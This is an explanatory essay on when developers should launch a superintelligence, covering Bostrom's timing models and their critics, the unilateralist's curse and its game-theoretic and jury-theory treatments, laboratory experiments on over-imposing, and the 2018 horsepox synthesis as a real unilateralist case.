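| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
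|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Slow progress on safety can favour an early launch, because waiting adds little safety while people keep dying. Very fast progress also favours a fairly early launch, because the safety work is soon done.

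Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. In the case with a 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent progress, valuing each future year 3 per cent less than the one before lengthens the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, launching at once becomes best. If people also care less about each extra year the more years they already expect, the best delay is 1.1 years.

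His most realistic versions separate the time before a system exists from the time after. Researchers can learn far more once they have the system to study, so he assumes a burst of safety progress then, followed by a slowdown. In one scenario, developers should wait 1.3 years to launch a system that is ready today with a 20 per cent risk, and 6.3 years if the risk is 80 per cent. He summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then pause before releasing it.

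He also models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. These tests can rarely distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, but they still help because the developer can launch a system that keeps passing and hold back one that keeps failing. In one scenario, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and cut the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, they shorten the wait by two years and slightly raise the risk, but people still gain overall.

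The best launch date also varies from person to person. Someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose and less time to wait. A summary of the paper titled *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* notes that Western politicians tend to be old, which gives them a personal reason to hurry. These differences would make launch dates vary more even if everyone agreed about the risk.

Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for later work, along with matters he calls "arcane", such as the moral status of AI systems. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, for instance by moving development to less careful countries. He says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

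### What the critics say

Many readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to its narrow view of what people want. On the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit argued that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, which a calculation in years of good life misses. Bostrom replied that he was examining the person-affecting view as one part of a more complicated ethics, not endorsing it as the whole truth. He added that although love for one's children favours waiting, love for one's parents favours hurrying.

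Oliver Habryka called the attitude behind the calculation "deeply sociopathic". He argued that earlier generations following the same reasoning would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and probably would have ended humanity long ago. Bostrom answered that governments already give little weight to people in future millennia, and that philosophers routinely work out what follows from positions they don't hold. Habryka accepted that governments care more about the present, but thought this was very different from being indifferent to extinction.

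The results depend heavily on that indifference. One commenter recalculated the delays for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the delay rose from 8 months to 11 years, which cut the risk at launch from about 19 to 6 per cent. These people could still expect to live another 1,000 years or so. They would no longer choose an immediate launch in any of the recalculated cases.

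The same commenter also pointed to a footnote that lets the risk of catastrophe stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Read that way, the simplest model implies that it would be acceptable to kill 97 per cent of people for certain to give the rest 1,400 years each. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, which doesn't make a risk acceptable, and that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not. This answers the charge that he would accept such a trade, but he also concedes that a longer average life isn't enough to justify a launch.

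The commenter cousin_it objected that the calculation includes no outcome worse than death. An AI that obeyed a few powerful people might let them dominate everyone else forever, which could be worse. Another participant answered that nobody would have an economic reason to keep servants once machines did everything better, though this wouldn't stop people who enjoy domination. If such outcomes are at all likely, the highest acceptable risk is lower than the paper's figures.

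Several people asked about other ways to avoid death, such as anti-ageing medicine or freezing bodies for later revival. According to the paper, these could matter a great deal. If people became confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching. But the paper gives no estimate of how likely this is, and in the discussion Bostrom said only that technical progress in longevity medicine had been slow.

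The model also overstates how deadly waiting is. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.8 per cent of the world's population. The model uses 2.5 per cent because it spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people alive today will die in old age. With a death rate of 0.8 per cent, the best delay for a 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent progress rises from 8 months to more than ten years. The correction matters less if a successful launch also doubles the quality of life and people discount the future by 3 per cent a year, in which case the best delay rises from nothing to about two years.

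Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk with their lives. He also suspects that the paper's caveats let its author disown a conclusion that readers will take away regardless. Kulveit made a similar prediction, and there is some evidence for it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised the paper under a heading that ended "so we should go for it", although he mentioned in the next line that a pause near the end might make sense. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that might have to choose the launch date.

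### When the best date is early

Even if Bostrom is right about the harm of delay, a group of developers can launch too soon. In his second model, if the risk is 50 per cent today and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is 9.4 years away. A developer that estimates today's risk at 30 per cent will choose a date 4.8 years too early. Estimates of the risk already differ by this much, so errors of about five years are possible.

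| Launch | Risk of catastrophe at launch | Life expectancy today |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8 years early | 34% | 844 years |
| On the best date | 19% | 910 years |
| 5.8 years late | 10% | 874 years |

In this model, launching too early reduces people's life expectancy by nearly twice as much as launching too late by the same amount of time. Anyone who also cares about future generations has more reason to fear an early launch, because it nearly doubles the chance that those generations will never exist.

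The pause that Bostrom recommends has the same weakness. Suppose five developers each have a finished system and should wait 1.3 years, but their estimates of the right pause have a standard deviation of six months. The first will launch about seven months early on average, cutting the pause almost in half. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead for extra precautions, partly because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But a competitor that underestimates the danger would end it too soon.

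If all five developers have to agree before anyone launches, any one of them can block the launch, so it happens on the latest date that any of them estimates to be best, instead of the earliest. On average, this is 5.8 years too late. In the case above, the delay lowers life expectancy by 4 per cent. If the risk today is only 5 per cent, and launching at once is therefore best, the same delay lowers it by 11 per cent. About 360 million people would die in those 5.8 years, though a superintelligence might not have saved all of them.

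Delay could also go on much longer than anyone intended. In the model, the remaining wait shrinks by a year for each year that passes, because the risk keeps falling. One commenter had worried that the recommended wait would stay the same every year. People may be less consistent than the model, and Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Even consistent people could postpone a launch indefinitely if each successive group in charge were healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion. Competition would prevent endless delay because any one developer could end it by launching, which is also why the first launch tends to come too early.

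## Would a fully rational actor still launch too readily?

A developer that is ready to launch before anyone else can learn something from that fact. Suppose five developers have each studied whether to launch a superintelligence, and only one thinks the time is right. It may have noticed a benefit that the others missed, but it is more likely to have underestimated a danger, since it has the most favourable of five uncertain estimates. The naive actors in the basic model ignore this clue. A rational actor would use it, and could do so without knowing what anyone else had decided:

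1. If another developer launches, this developer's choice makes no difference.
2. It therefore needs to consider only the case in which it is *decisive*, meaning that nobody else launches.
3. In that case, the others have presumably judged the launch a bad idea.
4. They judge about as well as it does, so its own estimate is probably too high.
5. It should launch only if the project still looks worthwhile after it has lowered that estimate.

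Bostrom and colleagues took this reasoning from auction theory, where it explains how rational bidders avoid the winner's curse. Such bidders practise *bid shading*, which means bidding what the object is likely to be worth given that they have won it. Suppose five people bid for a jar of coins, and their estimates of its value have errors with a standard deviation of $2. The highest estimate is on average $2.33 too high. A bidder who estimates $10 should therefore expect the jar to be worth about $7.67 if that estimate is the highest, and should bid no more than that. Armstrong recommends the same discount for projects that any one actor can start. Where any one actor can block a project, he recommends the opposite adjustment, because a lone objector has probably underestimated its value.

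Bradford Saad, a philosopher at Oxford, recommends this method in *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*. He points out that being the only one to act may also be a sign that an actor is less reliable than the others. The method also applies to timing. The further a developer's planned launch is ahead of everyone else's preferred date, the more the developer should lower its estimate of the value of launching then.

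### How high to set the bar

In the simplest version of this adjustment, an actor launches only if its estimate exceeds a threshold above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best threshold for a group whose members all use the same one. Measured in standard deviations of the error, it is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. The same calculation gives about 1.13 for five. The table compares five actors who use this threshold with five naive ones.

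| True value of the project | Chance that naive actors launch it | Chance that actors with the threshold launch it |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 58% | 8% |
| −0.5 | 84% | 23% |
| +0.5 | over 99% | 78% |
| +1 | over 99% | 95% |

The threshold prevents most of the bad launches and sacrifices relatively few good ones, without requiring the actors to communicate. But the calculation assumes that they know how many others there are, how widely everyone's errors vary, and that the errors are independent. It also assumes that they know how the true values of such projects are distributed, here normally with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If superintelligence launches were worth −1 on average instead, even a lone developer would need an estimate above +1 before it launched.

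Each actor must also know that the others are using the same threshold. If the other four are naive, they launch on any estimate above zero, so each one that holds back must have had an estimate below zero. That is stronger evidence against the project than an estimate below 1.13, so a rational actor should raise its own threshold to about 3.3. This would do little to protect the group, because the four naive actors would still launch a project worth −1 about half the time.

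Bostrom and colleagues doubted that many people could make this calculation. People are only approximately rational, and the value of a real project is seldom a single number that they can easily compare. Without doing the calculation, a board of directors can still ask whether it would want to launch if it knew that every other developer had examined the case and declined.

### Why naive actors would change their minds

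*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the most serious criticism of the model. It argues that the curse threatens only those who act on their own judgment without considering what it would imply if their choice decided the outcome, and that acting this way is irrational. Informal discussions often describe the curse more broadly, as a trap for any group of altruists who can act alone.

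In the post's example, scientists have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and must each decide whether to publish. In the superintelligence version, a launch starts out equally likely to be good or bad. Each of n developers receives one piece of evidence, favourable or unfavourable, which is correct with probability p. The developers all want the same outcome, consider a bad launch and a missed good one equally serious mistakes, and can't communicate.

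The mathematics comes from research on juries. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies what happens when jurors must agree unanimously to convict and each considers when their own vote would change the verdict. A single juror can prevent a conviction, just as a single developer can launch when all the others want to wait.

The proof that rational developers would not behave naively starts by supposing that they do.

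1. Every developer launches exactly when its evidence is favourable.
2. One developer with favourable evidence considers the case in which it is decisive. All n − 1 others have held back, so their evidence must be unfavourable.
3. A favourable piece of evidence multiplies the odds that the launch is good by p/(1 − p), and an unfavourable one divides them by the same amount. Starting from even odds, one favourable piece and n − 1 unfavourable ones give odds of ((1 − p)/p)^(n − 2).
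4. Evidence that is right more often than not has p above one half. With three or more developers, these odds are therefore worse than even.
5. The developer would do better to hold back, although its own evidence is favourable.

Naive behaviour is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, because a developer that expected everyone else to act naively would not do so itself. If the evidence is right 75 per cent of the time and there are three developers, the decisive developer should put the chance that the launch is good at 25 per cent. With five developers the chance is 1 in 28, and with fifteen it is about 1 in 1.6 million.

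Rational developers could not all settle on never launching, either. If they did, each would hold back whatever its evidence, so the fact that the others were holding back would reveal nothing about what they had seen. A developer with favourable evidence would have only that evidence to go on, and because it gives a 75 per cent chance that the launch is good, the developer should launch. The others can work this out too, so everyone returns to the naive rule and the argument starts again.

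### Launching some of the time

The solution is for developers to randomise. Each launches with probability a when its evidence is favourable, and never launches when its evidence is unfavourable. The right value of a makes a developer with favourable evidence indifferent between launching and holding back.

1. If the launch is good, another developer receives favourable evidence with probability p and so holds back with probability 1 − pa.
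2. If the launch is bad, another developer holds back with probability 1 − (1 − p)a, which is larger.
3. Learning that all n − 1 others have held back therefore multiplies the odds that the launch is good by [(1 − pa)/(1 − (1 − p)a)]^(n − 1).
4. The developer's own evidence multiplies them by p/(1 − p). For it to be indifferent, the two factors must multiply to 1.
5. Solving for a gives a = (R − 1)/(p(1 + R) − 1), where R is short for (p/(1 − p))^(1/(n − 1)).

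With fifteen developers who are each right 75 per cent of the time, R is 3^(1/14), or 1.082, and a is about 0.15, so a developer with favourable evidence launches only about 15 per cent of the time. A single developer holds back 89 per cent of the time if the launch is good and 96 per cent if it is bad, so one developer's restraint is only weak evidence that the launch is bad. But when fourteen hold back, the odds that the launch is good fall by a factor of three, which exactly cancels one piece of favourable evidence.

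The chance that at least one of the fifteen developers launches a bad system is 1 − 0.9636^15, or 43 per cent. Naive developers would launch it 99 per cent of the time. If the fifteen took a majority vote, they would launch it less than 2 per cent of the time.

| Developers | Launches on favourable evidence | Bad launch, naive | Bad launch, rational | Good launch missed, rational | Either error, majority vote |
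|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 70% | 58% | 44% | 11% | 16% |
| 5 | 43% | 76% | 43% | 14% | 10% |
| 15 | 15% | 99% | 43% | 18% | 2% |
| Ever more | towards 0% | towards 100% | towards 42% | towards 19% | towards 0% |

The post's main point is that a group of rational developers doesn't become certain to launch a bad system as it grows. But the group doesn't become more accurate either. Counting both bad launches and missed good ones, a group of fifteen is wrong 30 per cent of the time, while a lone developer following its own evidence would be wrong only 25 per cent of the time, despite having one-fifteenth as much evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found a similar result for juries, where the chance of convicting an innocent defendant can rise as the jury grows. The corresponding error here is missing a good launch, which rises from 11 to 19 per cent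 as the group grows from three.

### Why the balance is fragile

Armstrong (2012) had already examined this kind of group in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, an addendum to the original work. He proved that if identical actors can't communicate, the best strategy they can all follow is a Nash equilibrium. But if that strategy involves randomising, the equilibrium is weak, meaning one actor can change its probabilities without worsening the expected result.

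In the example with fifteen developers, suppose one stops randomising and launches whenever its evidence is favourable, instead of 15 per cent of the time. The chance of a bad launch rises from 43 to 55 per cent, and the chance of missing a good one falls from 18 to 5 per cent. Since both errors count equally, the group does no better or worse overall, so the developer has no reason to keep randomising. But if all fifteen make the same change, the chance of a bad launch returns to 99 per cent.

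Armstrong also thought it plausible that a group could do better by giving its members different roles. The table shows that he was right in this case. If the developers agreed in advance on the only one of them who could launch, the group's error rate would fall from 30 to 25 per cent, even though the other fourteen would ignore what they knew. But developers who could agree on this could probably also agree to compare their evidence.

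### Evidence that comes in degrees

Real developers don't decide at random whether to launch, and a more realistic version of the model doesn't require them to. *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (Duggan and Martinelli, 1998) allows each juror's evidence to vary continuously from weak to strong. Jurors then choose a cutoff and vote according to which side of it their evidence falls on. Only a juror whose evidence is exactly at the cutoff is indifferent. The thresholds that Bostrom and colleagues calculated are cutoffs of this kind.

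Rational actors do much better if their evidence can vary in strength. Suppose the same fifteen developers receive evidence that follows a bell curve, scattered widely enough that each would still be right 75 per cent of the time if forced to answer yes or no. They now launch a bad system about 13 per cent of the time, instead of 43, and miss a good one about 8 per cent of the time, instead of 18. A developer with faintly encouraging results can hold back and leave the launch to someone with very strong results. In the post's version, nobody can have stronger evidence than anyone else, so the developers have to randomise. A large part of the 43 per cent therefore comes from the assumption that evidence is either favourable or unfavourable, with no degrees of strength.

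How well very large groups do also depends on how strong evidence can be. In their 1998 paper, Duggan and Martinelli concluded that a jury that must be unanimous always keeps some risk of error, however large it grows. *A Bayesian model of voting in juries*, the version published in 2001, concludes only that the risk remains if there is a limit to the strength of any juror's evidence. Without such a limit, a huge group can set its cutoff so high that only overwhelming evidence would persuade anyone to act, and somebody will probably have that evidence if acting is right. No test available today could give a developer overwhelming evidence that a superintelligence is safe, so the case with limited evidence seems closer to the truth. The more encouraging result also requires a much larger group than five or ten developers.

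The result also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The table treats a bad launch and a missed good one as equally harmful, so a developer is willing to launch whenever it is more than 50 per cent confident that the system is good. Suppose instead that there are five developers, each of which wants to be 90 per cent confident and has evidence that is right 95 per cent of the time. If they act on their own evidence, they launch a bad system 23 per cent of the time. If they condition on being decisive, that falls to 5 per cent, but they also miss 37 per cent of good launches. If their evidence were right only 75 per cent of the time, none of them should launch, and neither should a developer with no rivals.

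### How much the criticism changes

The post doesn't dispute the original mathematics, and it acknowledges that Bostrom and colleagues discussed much of its argument. Their abstract describes what happens if each actor relies on "her own personal judgment". They also proposed the principle of conformity, which says that actors should act alone less often, by enough to remove the group's bias, and they suggested conditioning on being decisive as one way to follow it. The post therefore corrects people who cite the curse as though good intentions and several actors were enough to produce it, and it shouldn't be treated as a refutation of the original work.

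Bostrom and colleagues wrote that sufficiently rational actors could lift the curse. On this point the post is more pessimistic than the work it criticises, and suggests that such actors can still make large errors. The comparison with majority voting supports the post. Even with graded evidence, fifteen rational developers launch a bad system 13 per cent of the time, while a majority vote would do so less than 2 per cent of the time, so reasoning about what others probably know works much less well than finding out.

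Developers who want the same thing may need very little communication to pool their evidence. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) added limited discussion to the jury model and identified general conditions under which jurors would vote sincerely. When evidence is simply favourable or unfavourable, one non-binding show of hands is enough to reveal all of it, since nobody gains by misleading people with the same aims. Duggan and Martinelli note that this is harder when jurors' opinions reflect subtle differences in how they see the evidence. For example, fifteen developers could learn that nine of them favoured a launch without learning how strongly or why.

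### When developers start from different beliefs

The economist Robert Aumann proved that people who reason perfectly by the rules of probability must have identical estimates if two conditions hold. First, they have the same *priors*, the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence. Second, their rationality and their current estimates are *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. If developers met these conditions, the decision to launch would not depend on whichever of them had the most favourable estimate, although they could still all be wrong.

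Bostrom and colleagues doubt that the theorem applies to real disagreements, mainly because it assumes identical priors. For example, two developers might read the same safety report and agree that it triples the odds of a good outcome. If one initially thought a good outcome 50 per cent likely and the other 10 per cent, they would now put it at 75 and 25 per cent. They could discuss the report for a year and still disagree, because the gap comes from their priors. Making everyone's honest estimate common knowledge is also hard, for the same reasons that sharing data is hard.

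*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* replies that different priors don't fully restore the original result, especially if the evidence is accurate. In the following example, this reply holds when the evidence is accurate but fails when it is weaker. An enthusiast begins 90 per cent sure that a launch would be good. Four others begin at 50 per cent and launch only if their evidence is favourable. If everyone's evidence is right 75 per cent of the time, the enthusiast should hold back even after a favourable result, because the restraint of the other four would lower the enthusiast's estimate of the chance of a good outcome to 25 per cent. If the evidence is right only 60 per cent of the time, the estimate remains about 73 per cent, and the enthusiast launches.

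Conditioning on being decisive therefore restrains an optimistic developer only if they think the others had good evidence. The evidence about superintelligence is weak and people's starting beliefs are far apart, so an unusually optimistic developer could reason flawlessly and still launch.

### How many others are holding back

To make these adjustments, an actor has to know roughly how many others could act. Suppose there are fifteen developers in the post's model, but each believes there are only five. Each will launch on favourable evidence 43 per cent of the time, instead of 15 per cent, and the chance of a bad launch rises from 43 to 82 per cent. Conversely, five developers who think there are fifteen will launch a bad system only 17 per cent of the time, but they will miss 56 per cent of good launches.

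Uncertainty about the number of developers is less harmful than a wrong belief about it. Duggan and Martinelli cite work by Roger Myerson, who analysed elections in which the number of voters is unknown but its distribution is known. His approach also works for developers. If their number varies randomly around a known average of at least three (following a Poisson distribution), the chance of a bad launch is 42 per cent, almost the same as when the number is known. The harm comes when secret projects lead everyone to underestimate the average.

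Counting developers isn't enough either, because some may be holding back for reasons other than thinking a launch unwise. The first developer to finish a superintelligence will for a time be the only one able to launch, so its rivals' failure to launch won't be evidence that they consider it unwise. It should instead ask what they would do if they had the same kind of system. Their public statements may help, but a developer eager to launch could easily persuade itself that its rivals would too. Teams that gave up on such systems because they thought them too dangerous also count as holding back.

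### Choices that go together

The number of developers needed for a launch affects what a developer learns from being decisive. If any two of five can launch together, one developer's support matters only when exactly one other is in favour and three are opposed. If each developer acts naively on evidence that is right 75 per cent of the time, this split means two favourable results and three unfavourable ones, which leave a 1 in 4 chance that the launch is good. That is much better than the 1 in 28 chance when any developer can launch alone, but it is still a reason to hold back.

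Saad accepts the method in general but thinks the rule of considering only the situations in which one's own choice matters may need qualifying when choices are correlated. In these cases, some actions make a difference together although no single one does, and one person's choice can be evidence of what others will choose.

Suppose five developers use the same tests and reason in the same way, so that they all launch or all hold back. Each could tell itself that its own choice makes no difference because the other four will launch anyway, and all five could launch a dangerous system without any of them feeling responsible. Asking what it would mean for its own choice to be decisive doesn't help a developer here, because none of them is ever the only one to launch. Each would do better to ask whether the launch would be good if everyone who reasoned as it did made the same choice.

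## What people do when one decision is enough

A perfectly rational developer would take into account what others might know before launching alone. The main experiments on whether people do this come from *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024), which reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, while laypeople played games for money. In each case, everyone who could impose an event on the group had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it.

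People imposed events too often. Many went ahead when acting looked only slightly better than not acting, even though others might have known something they didn't. People also disliked being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, so they sometimes turned down an event that looked desirable, but this tendency was usually weaker.

### Two boxes and one prize

The fifth experiment used a game simple enough to work out in full. Kunal Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, rebuilt it as a computer simulation with these rules:

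1. A prize is in box A or box B, with equal probability. The group opens A unless somebody decides otherwise.
2. Each player privately receives a signal that points to one of the boxes and has a strength from 51 to 100. A signal of strength 70 is right 70 per cent of the time.
3. Each player has already chosen a threshold, the weakest signal on which they will act.
4. A player imposes B if their signal points to B and is at least as strong as their threshold.
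5. If even one player imposes, the whole group opens B.

A player with no partners should act on any signal for B. In a group, however, it is evidence for A if nobody else has imposed B. Suppose five players all use a threshold of 76, and one of them receives a signal for B of exactly that strength. If the other four hold back, the chance that the prize is in B is only 29 per cent, so this player should hold back too.

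The thresholds below are Baldava's approximations, fitted to the data from Lewis and colleagues. The chosen thresholds are for a prize of one cent, and the best thresholds are from the Nash equilibrium. The last two columns follow from the rules if everyone in the group uses the same threshold.

| Players | Threshold people chose | Best threshold | Wrongly opens B, chosen threshold | Wrongly opens B, best threshold |
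|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76 | 75 | 17% | 18% |
| 5 | 76 | 83 | 27% | 14% |
| 10 | 76 | 90 | 46% | 10% |
| 50 | 77 | 97 | 94% | 6% |

People hardly adjusted their thresholds to the size of the group, raising them by about a quarter of a point for every ten extra players when they should have raised them steeply. Groups of three do about as well as they could, but groups of fifty find the prize only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than opening a box at random. A lone player who followed the signal would find it about 75 per cent of the time.

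Real players also have different thresholds, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points in Baldava's approximation. In a group of five, this variation raises the chance of wrongly opening B from 27 to about 32 per cent, because the players with the lowest thresholds act on weak signals and bind everyone else.

### Not wanting to be the one to blame

A threshold of 76 is still far above 51. A lone player would choose it if opening B by mistake felt about three times as bad as missing the prize by leaving A open. Some of that caution may come from a vague sense that others know something too, and the threshold alone doesn't show how much each motive contributes.

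When the prize rose from one cent to a dollar, the threshold people chose rose by 4.4 points, to about 80. The best threshold doesn't depend on the prize, since a wrong choice loses the same amount either way. The extra caution looks more like fear of responsibility than a correction for what others know.

It can have the same effect, though. With five players, a threshold of 80 cuts the chance of wrongly opening B from 27 to 18 per cent, close to the best achievable 14. With three players that threshold is too high, and the group misses a prize in box B 26 per cent of the time, compared with 16 at the best threshold. With fifty players it makes little difference, because somebody still wrongly opens B 82 per cent of the time. This agrees with Lewis and colleagues' report that responsibility aversion reduces over-imposing when only a few people can impose and they know the stakes are high.

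One likely reason is that players in larger groups are less likely to bear the blame alone. If the prize is in A and a player wrongly imposes B, the chance that somebody else has done so as well is 22 per cent in a group of five and 94 per cent in a group of fifty.

### From players to companies

The few organisations that might launch a superintelligence all know that the stakes are high. If their leaders behave like the participants in these experiments, the chance of a mistaken launch is lower than the 58 per cent that the basic model gives for five naive actors and a project worth −1. But the participants decided as individuals, and companies have many ways to avoid leaving anyone solely responsible.

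A chief executive who launches with the board's consent and a favourable report from an outside evaluator can share the blame with both. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) studies outcomes of group decisions for which no agent is individually responsible. It proves that, when everyone has perfect information, a procedure rules out such outcomes only if it is what the paper calls an elected dictatorship, and few boards would describe themselves that way.

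Extra approvals could therefore make each approver less cautious. In the earlier example, requiring three independent approvals cut the risk of launch to 0.4 per cent for a project worth −1. If sharing the blame made each approver lower the bar by one standard deviation, each would accept the project half the time, and all three would accept it 12.5 per cent of the time. That is still slightly better than one careful person deciding alone, but most of the benefit of the extra approvals would be lost.

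Some evidence suggests that groups are more restrained than individuals. In laboratory experiments on whether to interfere with other people's choices, Doerrenberg, Feldhaus and colleagues (2023), in *Groups are more Libertarian than Individuals*, found that groups left others more freedom. In the chat logs, participants were reluctant to propose an intervention to their group, even when they would have intervened on their own. Board members might be similarly reluctant to propose a launch that affects everyone. But if their company has spent years and billions of dollars preparing to launch, they may instead be reluctant to propose stopping.

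Competition has a similar effect. In the box game, leaving A open is the default, and nobody gets the blame for it. But if a chief executive holds back while a rival launches, shareholders may blame the executive for losing the race, and the executive may feel responsible for whatever the rival's system does. Fear of responsibility could then become a reason to launch. If people hand control to a system through a long series of small delegations, they may not be afraid to make any of them.

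The experiments are better evidence about how people reason than about how often companies will err. The professionals were responding to scenarios, and the prizes in the box game were tiny. I don't expect a board to choose a threshold of 76, but a board could easily make the same mistake of neglecting how many other people can act.

### The horsepox synthesis

Lewis and colleagues open with a real case. In January 2018, *PLOS One* published a paper by Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans, who had built a horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Noyce and Evans were virologists at the University of Alberta, and Lederman ran Tonix Pharmaceuticals, which paid for the work. The team ordered the DNA by mail, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the reported cost as $100,000.

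Horsepox doesn't make people ill, but it is closely related to the virus that causes smallpox, so a published method for making horsepox might help somebody make the smallpox virus. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, before vaccination wiped it out by 1980. Hardly anyone is now immune, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the virus.

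According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), Evans first described the experiment at a World Health Organization meeting in November 2016, and two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* accepted it. The Pandora Report (2024) lists three reasons the researchers gave for the work: to show that the synthesis was possible, to develop a virus that attacks cancer cells, and to test a possible smallpox vaccine. Lederman hoped for a vaccine safer than existing ones, Michigan Public (2018) reported.

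Later that year, *PLOS Pathogens* invited both sides to make their case in a collection, which *Horsepox* (Coyne, 2018) introduced. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) argued that skilled scientists didn't need their earlier paper as a blueprint, because the relevant knowledge was already in print, and that the work still took advanced training and facilities that few people have. They had obtained their university's approvals and a legal review, and four Canadian federal agencies had evaluated the paper at their request. They called the risk "clear, if unquantifiable", and thought governments should control dangerous viruses rather than try to hold back the technology.

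In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, Inglesby (2018) replied that the main danger was the information, which ordinary laboratory safety reviews aren't designed to assess. Evans belonged to the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research, but the team didn't seek approval from the committee, which learned of the work only after it was finished. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said it would have shared its own sample of horsepox, so the vaccine research may not have needed a synthetic virus, and it certainly didn't need a published method. Inglesby also rejected the first of the three reasons, because anyone could justify creating a new danger by saying that doing so proves the danger exists.

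The vaccine itself was doubtful. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, pointed out that its promised benefit rested on four assumptions:

- the modern vaccine descends directly from horsepox;
- horsepox would be safer;
- current vaccines aren't safe enough;
- there is real demand for another.

He found serious weaknesses in all four. Newer vaccines already had good safety records, and the American government, the only buyer large enough to matter, had said it wasn't interested in funding a new type.

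Other experts thought the critics exaggerated the danger. Thiel, who had handled the paper as its academic editor, wrote in *Synthetic viruses* (2018) that other scientists had already reported each of its methods. DiEuliis and Gronvall judged in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* (2018) that the paper was not a recipe for smallpox, though it could guide people who were already highly skilled. They added that secrecy also does harm, for example by keeping useful results from public health officials abroad. But Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist on the WHO committee, said the paper contained things he wouldn't have known how to do.

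Whatever its merits, the decision to publish was a unilateralist situation. Several journals could refuse, but as Inglesby put it, "it only requires one willing publication". Tonix later synthesised vaccinia, the virus used in smallpox vaccines, which it announced in January 2020. Koblentz (2020) observed in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that hardly anyone seemed to notice.

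### Why one case cannot show the curse at work

In *Horsepox synthesis*, Gregory Lewis (2018) asked whether the synthesis was a case of the unilateralist's curse, and imagined one scientist in 100 deciding to pursue research that ought to be left alone. If each of 100 scientists independently had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 63 per cent. Applying this calculation to horsepox would require knowing how many scientists could have done the work, how many considered it, and why the rest did not go ahead.

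Experts disagree about how many people could have done the synthesis. DiEuliis and Gronvall stressed how much skill it took. In 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* described the published protocol as one that many molecular biologists could carry out. Publication may have turned a small group of potential actors into a large one. Lewis and colleagues write only that other researchers "might have refrained for biosecurity reasons". Some may instead have lacked money or interest, or never had the idea. The two journals that rejected the paper may have done so for ordinary scientific reasons.

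When someone goes ahead with a project, the odds that it is good depend heavily on how many others considered it and declined. Suppose five naive actors consider a project that is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. If we know only that somebody went ahead, the odds are about 1.7 to 1 that the project is good, because at least one of the five will almost always go ahead with a good project. If we know that exactly one went ahead and the other four judged it a mistake, the project is about 150 times as likely to be bad as good. In the horsepox case, we know that somebody went ahead but not how many others considered the project and declined.

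It is also unclear whether publication was a mistake. Any harm may come decades from now, and publication has done some good by leading the American government and the companies that sell synthetic DNA to look for ways to screen orders better. Even if the decision was wrong, the reason may not have been that Noyce and Evans overestimated the benefit to the public. They were paid consultants for Tonix and co-inventors on related patent applications. They may have been sincere, but an outsider can't easily tell an honest error from the influence of money.

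Collecting more cases like this one would not solve the problem, because people remember lone actors who caused a scandal or did great good, while a project that everyone declined leaves little trace. In the box game, by contrast, the experimenters know where the prize is and can count every player who held back.

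## Deferring to laws, votes and other people

If fifty people play the box game the way the players did, the group finds the prize little more than half the time. Any one of them deciding alone would find it about three times in four, so the group would do better to let one player choose for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg think that people who can start a project alone often need a rule of this kind, because few of them can calculate how much to discount their own opinion.

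Under their *principle of conformity*, anyone "acting out of concern for the common good in a unilateralist situation" should reduce their likelihood of starting or blocking the project alone "to a level that ex ante would be expected to lift the curse". *Ex ante* here means before anyone knows who holds which opinion. A policy lifts the curse if a group whose members all follow it should expect people acting alone to cause neither too many projects nor too few.

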